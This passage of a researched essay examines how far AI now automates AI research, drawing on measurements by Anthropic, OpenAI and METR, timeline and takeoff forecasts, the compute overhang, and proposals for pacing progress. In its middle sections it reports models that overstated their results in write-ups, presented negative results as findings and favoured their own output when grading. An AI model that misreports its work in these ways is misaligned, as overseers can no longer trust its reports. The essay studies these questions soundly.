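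Delays also make an explosion harder to recognise from outside. If a company's software improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, Jones's equation would suggest that it was heading for infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that growth can keep speeding up like this indefinitely without reaching infinity in a finite time. A value of r above 1, measured over a few years, is therefore only limited evidence about future growth. Ord suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, which would show how much faster the loop could still become.

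### Software, chips and money

A company would also use its AI researchers outside software, where they could design better chips and help run the factories. The money they earned could buy more chips and factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each of these feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress on its own: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

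Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. Suppose AI research improves both software and chips, and AI labour is proportional to software quality times chip performance. If research effort grows at rate g, software improves at r₁ × g and chips at r₂ × g, where r₁ and r₂ are the returns in each field. AI labour then grows at (r₁ + r₂) × g, so progress accelerates if r₁ + r₂ is greater than 1. For example, returns of 0.7 in software and 0.5 in chips would be enough together, although neither would be enough alone.

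*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to the whole economy. It includes a technological loop, in which each field of research helps the others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

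More chips would also relieve the shortage of compute for experiments. But chip factories take years to build, so the chip loops have long generation times, and Ord's argument about delays applies especially to them. For the first few years after automating AI research, a company would depend mainly on the software loop, to which Forethought gives only even odds.

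## How close present AI systems are, and what forecasts say

No company has an AI system that can do all of AI research yet, so nobody has seen the feedback loop at full strength. When it could start depends on how soon AI can do the work and how much the work then costs, and cheap compute affects both.

### Two ways cheap compute affects the date

Cheap compute allows larger training runs and more experiments, which may bring human-level AI sooner. Nobody knows how much compute that will take, but suppose a company needs a thousand times its present effective compute. Each year its spending triples, chips give 49% more performance per dollar, and better algorithms make training three times as efficient. Its effective compute then grows about 13-fold a year and reaches the goal in 2.7 years. It would take 3.1 years if chips stopped getting cheaper, and 4.6 years if the budget stopped growing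 instead, so at these rates a growing budget matters much more than cheaper chips.

Trends that depend on rising spending can slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the figures METR revised in January 2026, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing about tenfold a year. It links this pace to companies' growing spending on reinforcement learning and forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizable share of their compute. Even so, it suggests a median of three years to AGI.

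Cheap compute also shortens the time between the first AI that can do a job and the first one worth using for it. If an AI researcher costs ten times as much as a human expert, an employer gains little from it until the price falls. At the rates given earlier, that could take from 11 months to nearly six years. METR has proposed a measure, the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder describes as a way to calculate when AI agents become more expensive than people.

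Price does not currently seem to be the main obstacle to automating AI research. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at public prices, which would buy eight hours of an expert's time at Greenblatt's rate of $300 an hour. At the 90th percentile, daily use was $23,000. OpenAI is spending this on agents that still need a good deal of supervision, so it would presumably pay for agents that need much less.

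### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that Claude carried out 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. These figures call for caution because Anthropic's own models did the rating. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models tended to prefer their own output to better human work. A constant bias would make the 26% too high but wouldn't explain such a steep rise, although a change in how the models rated the work could distort the trend too.

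OpenAI measured activity more directly in *Research acceleration*. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company also had much more compute than the year before. Fewer researchers were asking for help in one of its main technical support channels, and one team had stopped holding help sessions because so few people came.

OpenAI's November update adds success rates. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight. The Russian technology site iXBT gives further figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Success varied greatly with the kind of work:

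| Task | Share agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| monitoring training runs | 79% |
| answering technical questions | 72% |
| launching training runs | 35% |
| building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| writing code for running finished models | 25% |

These rates depend partly on what researchers choose to delegate. If they delegate harder work as agents improve, the rates will understate the improvement.

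OpenAI also asked its staff where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. Researchers in safety and in post-training (the later stages of training) said people had come up with all of them. Some who worked on pretraining, the main stage, had developed ideas together with Codex, and one said that Codex had suggested important ones. Staff still thought they were better than Codex at choosing research directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher was not at all sure this would stay true for long.

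Anthropic has some evidence that this advantage is shrinking. In an experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Directing a project for months is harder than choosing well at one point, but it consists largely of such choices.

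### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

If the 26% of work that Claude led in August took no time, and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps people with the rest, or smaller, if much of what Claude does is extra work that nobody would otherwise have done.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, warn that the slowest part of research could hold back the whole process. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time. Epoch AI rates how far AI automates each of more than sixty tasks, on a scale from 0 to 5, so later ratings could show which tasks lag behind.

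Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree, and the condition is hard to meet, because an agent can easily write 100 lines where a person would have written 30.

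Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are not conclusive. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers of this kind. By the autumn, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

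Even if staff are right about their own productivity, overall progress speeds up by less. Anthropic earlier estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a guess that fivefold would be enough. It puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at about eightfold. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each conversion to the 12-fold gain, on the assumption that progress rises with a fixed power of productivity.

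| Source of the conversion | Productivity gain needed to double progress | Progress with a 12-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5-fold | 2.9 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8-fold | 2.3 times |
| Anthropic | about 40-fold | 1.6 times |

OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, a question that discourages exaggeration. The median answer among 101 respondents was 40% of their team's headcount or, as a separate choice, 30% of its compute. If a team would do as well with the agents and 60% of its people as with everyone and no agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If they made each person 12 times as productive, the team could give up more than 90% of its people and still get as much done. People may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues, and the two companies' staff use different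 models, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the 12-fold figure.

### How much faster models are improving

A better approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

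METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the present acceleration in AI progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without it, the pace would have been about 1.2, so progress would be about 1.6 times as fast with AI assistance as without it.

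The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other companies speed up too. In the same reply, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

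In August, Anthropic did not yet think AI had made its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Models can also improve faster for reasons unrelated to automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models. METR also thinks causes other than automation played a large part in the faster progress of late 2025.

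OpenAI's figures show a much smaller acceleration. iXBT reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, although its agent use grew 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. The two rates cover overlapping periods and different sets of models, so the 17% difference doesn't cleanly measure what agents contributed. It does show that agent use can grow greatly without a comparable rise in the pace of progress.

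### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could reach self-sustaining acceleration, in which it keeps speeding up its own development without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues, who rely on that analysis, say that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for such acceleration but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

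METR's doubling does not meet this definition, because Anthropic kept adding chips and people throughout the year. A company could also double its pace once and then accelerate no further. To show self-sustaining acceleration, it would have to hold staff and compute fixed and find that each further doubling of its software quality took less time than the one before.

The growth model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how far AI is from making progress accelerate. If AI supplies only a share s of research labour, better software enlarges only that share, so progress accelerates only if s × r is above 1. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9, AI would have to supply 53% to 83% of the labour. Anthropic's 26% is about a third to a half of that, if one treats the share of work Claude led as its share of labour. With the estimate of 0.96 based on OpenAI's spending,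 s × r would be just below 1 even with full automation.

### Tests of whole research projects

Agents working unaided have done less well in outside tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people recently discovered. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models had never seen the paper about it. Their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated the results.

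Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. The comparison is also demanding, because researchers publish the methods that work, and many good researchers would fail to match a particular published method within a fixed budget. A test with many methods and human competitors would show more clearly how far behind the models are.

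Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

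The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken. They tested these on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments. They finished with hours left and more than half the budget for running the model unspent.

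Those runs used Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a general agent program. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay suggested that the program might have caused some of the failures, since budgeting and knowing when to stop depend on it as well as on the model. Kirgis and colleagues had repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex, and nearly all the same failures recurred. Two projects are still a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate.

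Reproducing published research has been much easier for AI systems. Anthropic notes that they succeeded about 20% of the time on one benchmark in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve on it 15 months later. An agent that reproduces a result has a known result to aim for. Hong's tests, which used real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, found the same kind of weakness in newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when scored against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and none of the six models fully met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

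These failures are compatible with METR's finding. Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, who can supply the judgement that the agents in these tests lacked. A company's research can therefore speed up greatly even before it has an AI that does research well alone.

### Forecasts of when AI could do the research

Chan and colleagues extrapolate from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. They say that if the trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take an expert several months.

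The three-month trend implies an earlier date than that if one starts from newer models. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. If the horizon doubled every three months from there, it would reach about 6,500 hours by mid-2028, or more than three years of full-time work. With the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli uses, it would reach about six months of work, and with the old seven-month doubling time, only about five weeks. But 16 hours was already near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure as they grow.

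The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's projection from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. A straight line through Anthropic's figures of 1% and 26% would reach 100% in November 2027. This extrapolation could easily be wrong, because the first quarter of the work was presumably the easiest to hand over.

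The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved his forecast to an early date in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave a later date in a debate Patel published two weeks afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers.

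| Forecaster | When made | What AI would do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | November 2026 | lead Anthropic's internal research; nearly automate it | mid-2027; end of 2027 |
| OpenAI (a target) | September 2026 | work as an AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | 2026 | complete research projects lasting months | mid-2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | match the best AI researchers; match the best experts in every field | within a couple of years; by 2030 |
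| Erdil | November 2026 | surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion; fully automate work | 20% chance before 2029; median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | do every job better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |

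Much of the spread between forecasts arises because they cover different events. Somebody could expect AI to take over AI research by 2029 and still agree with the institute's panel, because the panel's milestone covers every desk job, including those with little training data. The panel's medians are also conditional on the milestone arriving this century, and its members answered before most of the results described here came out.

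The 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. That forecast has already proved too cautious, since training small models is now a standard benchmark task for agents.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about capability. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that improving scores on checkable tasks will lead to AI that can do every kind of research, while the extrapolations depend on AI gaining the missing judgement as it becomes able to do longer tasks. AI's rapid progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind, but it is weaker evidence about research in which an agent has to notice for itself that it hasn't yet answered its question. Repeating the study by Kirgis and colleagues with each new generation of models would test this directly.

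Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on what AI can do. Anthropic and Redwood Research can start from the same productivity gain and still differ eightfold on how much it would take to double the pace of progress, because they disagree about how much compute and other inputs limit research. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this because it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that some bottlenecks become visible only when progress reaches them, as happened with the electricity supply for data centres.

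## What cheap compute does to the speed and shape of takeoff

Takeoff is the period from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. How long it lasts depends partly on how much compute exists at the start. A company with enough chips could have millions of AI researchers within days of finishing the first one, while a company that could barely run a handful would have to wait for more chips or more efficient software.

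### The hardware overhang

Some early forecasts held that human-level AI would arrive soon after computers as powerful as the brain became cheap. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) attribute versions of this view to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. Critics doubted that the software would come so easily, so Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if software were the last thing missing.

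Sandberg argues in *Why early singularities are softer* that chips keep improving while researchers look for the ideas still missing for human-level AI. By the time somebody finds them, affordable computers are far more powerful than one such AI needs. The owner of this surplus, called a hardware overhang, can immediately run many copies of the AI, or run it faster or at a larger size. Salamon (2011), writing for the institute that later became MIRI, emphasised that if software arrives last, the first AIs may think far faster than people from the start.

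The longer the software for human-level AI arrives after the hardware is good enough to run it, the more copies a fixed budget will buy. If AI chips keep improving by 49% a year, their recent rate, a ten-year delay would allow 54 times as many copies as no delay, and a twenty-year delay about 2,900 times as many.

If hardware is what limits AI, there is little surplus compute, and the workforce grows only about as fast as hardware improves. Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff would start gradually and a late one would be very sharp, and he found it hard to make a coherent case for a late, smooth one. Sharp takeoffs worried him more because most societies would be unprepared for a breakthrough after decades of disappointment, and there would be little time to make the AI safe and a strong incentive to cut corners to be first.

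This makes cheap chips a possible danger. Sandberg briefly considered slowing Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, but doubted that anyone would want to. Another option was to speed up work on brain emulation so that the first emulations would arrive while hardware was still scarce. But if the neuroscience lagged behind, emulations would also arrive with a hardware overhang.

### How language models change the argument

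Sandberg's hardware-limited case assumes that running the first AI takes most of the available compute. But training a language model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the model can then run a great many copies. The first human-level AI could therefore come with an overhang even if a shortage of compute had delayed it for years. The exception would be a model that reached human level only by reasoning at enormous length, as in Greenblatt's example of a first AI that costs ten times as much as an expert.

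AI companies have found ways to use spare compute on imperfect models, by letting them reason for longer or make several attempts, whereas the software-limited case requires the surplus to stay unused until researchers find the last idea needed for human-level AI. Using some of the surplus early brings human-level AI sooner and leaves less to make the jump afterwards sharper.

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). That growth drew on a manufacturing overhang, since factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch to making AI chips. Few of the resulting chips are idle. The article describes frequent outages at Anthropic and at least three occasions when the company's attempts to free up capacity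 accidentally made its coding agent worse.

A compute overhang can exist even when all chips are in use, because a company can move chips from customers to AI researchers if it is willing to lose the revenue. If AI researchers needed no more compute to run than present models, OpenAI's compute could run roughly one to ten million of them. Even 6% of it, the share that Dean assumed in *AI 2027*, would run 60,000 to 600,000. The leading AI companies have only thousands of human researchers, so there would be an overhang.

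Companies have no similar surplus of compute for experiments. Researchers at AI companies were already queuing for chips in 2024, and a workforce many times larger would have far more ideas to test. With human-level AI, a company in 2026 could run a large number of AI researchers, as in Sandberg's software-limited case, but test only some of their ideas, as in his hardware-limited case. Research labour could then jump suddenly, with a much smaller jump in the pace of progress.

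### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023 Davidson built a detailed model of how long takeoff might last, with progress measured in effective compute. In the model, takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, which is well before human-level AI. It ends when AI could do all of them. Davidson thought it would probably take less than a year to get from there to superintelligence.

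Davidson's central guess was that training an AI able to do every task would take 10^36 calculations with 2020 algorithms, which is 10,000 times the effective compute needed for an AI able to do 20% of tasks. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and perhaps 100-fold. Covering the gap would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth, or two years at 100-fold. His model also includes AI speeding up the research that improves chips and algorithms, which shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5 in simulations.

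The table gives Davidson's probabilities, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. The last column measures takeoff by the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.

| Length of takeoff | All cognitive tasks, 10^36 calculations | All cognitive tasks, 10^31 calculations | AI research tasks, 10^36 calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| under 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
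| under 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Takeoff is faster in the middle column, where AI is easier to build and so arrives earlier. Sandberg concluded the opposite. In Davidson's model, if full automation needs little compute, the gap between partial and full automation can't be very large. An early start also leaves companies more room to expand training quickly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If full automation is very hard, AI may do many tasks for years before it can do the rest, so takeoff can be both late and smooth.

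Davidson did allow for an overhang. If nobody could train such an AI by about 2035, the world might by then have enough compute to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best existing models. Davidson thought using this compute to get more out of those models could bring full automation forward by about five years.

The disagreement with Sandberg therefore depends on how AI improves. If AI were useless until one final insight, takeoff would be the sharp jump Sandberg describes. Current systems already do a substantial share of AI research but can't do all of it, which better fits Davidson's picture of gradual automation.

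The results are very sensitive to the guess about training compute. When Davidson published the model, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, lowered the requirement to 3 × 10^29 calculations and the gap to a factor of 100, and doubled the returns to software research. With these settings, AI in the model automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and growth exploded in mid-2028. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. The two percentages for 2026 measure different things, but so far Kokotajlo's settings look more accurate than Davidson's.

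### AI 2027 and the models that followed

*AI 2027* describes a much shorter takeoff. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents begin to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* answers the objection that a shortage of compute would stretch takeoff over decades. About half of AI's progress since 2020 came from better algorithms. If AI researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast while compute stayed fixed, overall progress would still be five times as fast. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on algorithms being able to improve ten times as fast without many more experiments, which sceptics doubt.

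In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as it had predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI, they expected progress to be slower than that, because growth in training compute and research staff would probably slow.

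By then, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, had replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which covers both timelines and takeoff. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later. Much of the change came from assuming that AI speeds up research less than the old model had assumed in the period before it can do all of the coding. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the new date for superintelligence was 2034.

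The forecasts soon moved back toward earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data on the length of tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length required for automated coding from three years to one, after being impressed by a new Claude model. At the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo now assumed, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

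Task length was a weak basis for forecasting full automation, because nobody knows what length corresponds to it, or whether any does. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They subtract 1 from the speed-up factor, so that no speed-up counts as zero, estimate how fast the result doubles, and extend the trend to the level full automation would require.

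In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. They now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so they think a takeoff of less than a year from the first milestone to the second is quite likely.

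The revised model uses only the simulations that matched a speed-up of 1.7. Half of these reached an automated researcher by February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave a later date, because it implied slower growth in AI's contribution. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

A forecast that moves by years in both directions within twelve months can't be very precise. The latest change also relies heavily on METR's estimate for one company, while OpenAI's figures show a much smaller acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates greatly change when AI reaches a milestone.

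### How much less compute would slow takeoff

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a modified version of the AI Futures Model to estimate how much longer takeoff would last if a company lost nine tenths of its research chips and cut experiments, AI researchers and training by the same proportion. In the simulation, takeoff becomes about six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

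Takeoff slows by less than a factor of ten because the company can partly make up for the lost chips with better software. To reach any given level of ability, it needs more software progress than it would have needed with all its chips, and each further improvement is harder to find. The post's equations imply:

slowdown = (m × 10^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

Here, m is the factor by which the loss of chips reduces research effort, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research effort falls to a quarter (m = 4) and β is 0.5, takeoff takes 5.4 times as long. With the same drop in effort, it takes only m times as long, or 4 times, if β is close to zero, and nearly 10 times as long if β is very large.

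The simulations assume that the number of experiments limits research far more than the number of researchers does. The modellers based this assumption partly on a survey of AI researchers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves out researchers and finds that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of AI's time horizons. At the other extreme, if AI researchers could make progress with few experiments, losing chips would matter much less.

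### Who gains from cheap compute

An organisation with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so a scarcity of chips favours whoever already owns them. No AI company had most of the world's chips at the end of 2025, but a few large companies had far more than everyone else. But chips alone are not enough. Second Thoughts notes that xAI couldn't make use of Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic took over.

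Falling prices let smaller organisations do what only the leaders could afford a year or two earlier, but they don't by themselves reduce the leaders' advantage. Suppose a leading company can run a million AI researchers, and a rival with the same model and a tenth of the chips can run 100,000. If costs fall 4.6-fold a year, the rival will be able to run a million in 18 months, but the leader will then be able to run ten million.

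The leader's tenfold advantage in researchers would bring a smaller advantage in speed. Ten times as many researchers make progress 2.5 times as fast if the parallelisation exponent is 0.4, and five times as fast if it is 0.7. These diminishing returns help the rival, although the leader could also run ten times as many experiments.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in early 2025. Afterward, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* that many companies would soon produce models of that quality very cheaply, while the companies that could afford it would spend much more on stronger ones.

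Open-weight models spread abilities faster than falling prices alone would. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 Epoch AI estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by four months. That lead is short at today's pace, but a leader whose research went ten times as fast would make more than three years' worth of today's progress in four months.

Companies behind the leader can keep up only if they have something to copy. They often train their models on a stronger model's output, which they can do when that model is for sale. If the leader kept its best automated researchers for its own use, competitors couldn't train on their output. The leader would still find it hard to keep its technology secret. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an automated AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

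Spreading AI research capacity across many organisations has advantages and dangers. According to Chan and colleagues, laws and rival institutions restrain powerful organisations only while none of them can vastly outthink the others. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that prospect could tempt its rivals to strike first. Several groups with similar AI could keep one another in check. But if many organisations can run large AI workforces, more of them have to behave responsibly, and an agreement to slow down has to include more parties.

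### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work has time to keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger models. Safety and security research is exempt.

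Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Its existing models can still help with experiments, and the January run can use the results.

Waiting before using each new model has a larger effect, because it slows the feedback from better AI to faster research. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, Lifland estimates it would delay the first milestone by about two months and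 the second by three and a half to five months. In both cases, the first milestone is delayed by about one waiting period and the second by nearly two.

Outsiders can't verify much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. It accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and false statements to investors are illegal.

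A company that slows down alone also risks losing its lead. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race by competing at the frontier to set a good example. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore favours an international agreement. If the leader did slow down, though, its followers would have less to copy and might slow down too.

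### Limiting and reporting compute

Governments could instead limit how much compute companies use to improve AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Some of the safety research would also make AI more capable, so the proposal treats the effective share for improving capabilities as 10%.

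The article uses 18 months as an example of how long AI might take to go from doing all coding to surpassing top experts at almost everything. If a tenfold cut in research compute slowed this sixfold, it would take nine years. A company that now spends half its compute on research would face only a fivefold cut under the proposal, so the delay would be shorter.

A fixed limit gains most of its time early in takeoff, but according to the proposal, time is worth more later, when AI is both more dangerous and more useful for safety research. The proposed alternative is to let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress more at higher levels of ability. The public would also often get a model before the company could use it to build the next one.

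Any limit on compute could create a new overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and only if progress can then largely catch up. The model of a company with a tenth of its chips gives some idea of the size of this effect. At any given level of ability, the company's software is about 1.7 times as efficient as it would have been with all its chips. If the company suddenly got them back, its AI would for a while improve about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without the limit. Chips added worldwide in the meantime would make the jump larger, which is a reason to lift a limit gradually.

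Regulators can't enforce such limits without knowing how companies use their chips. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would help regulators find out. Governments could also treat a rapid shift of chips to AI researchers as a warning that takeoff was beginning, before the resulting models were on sale. Chan and colleagues add that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

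### Effects outside AI companies

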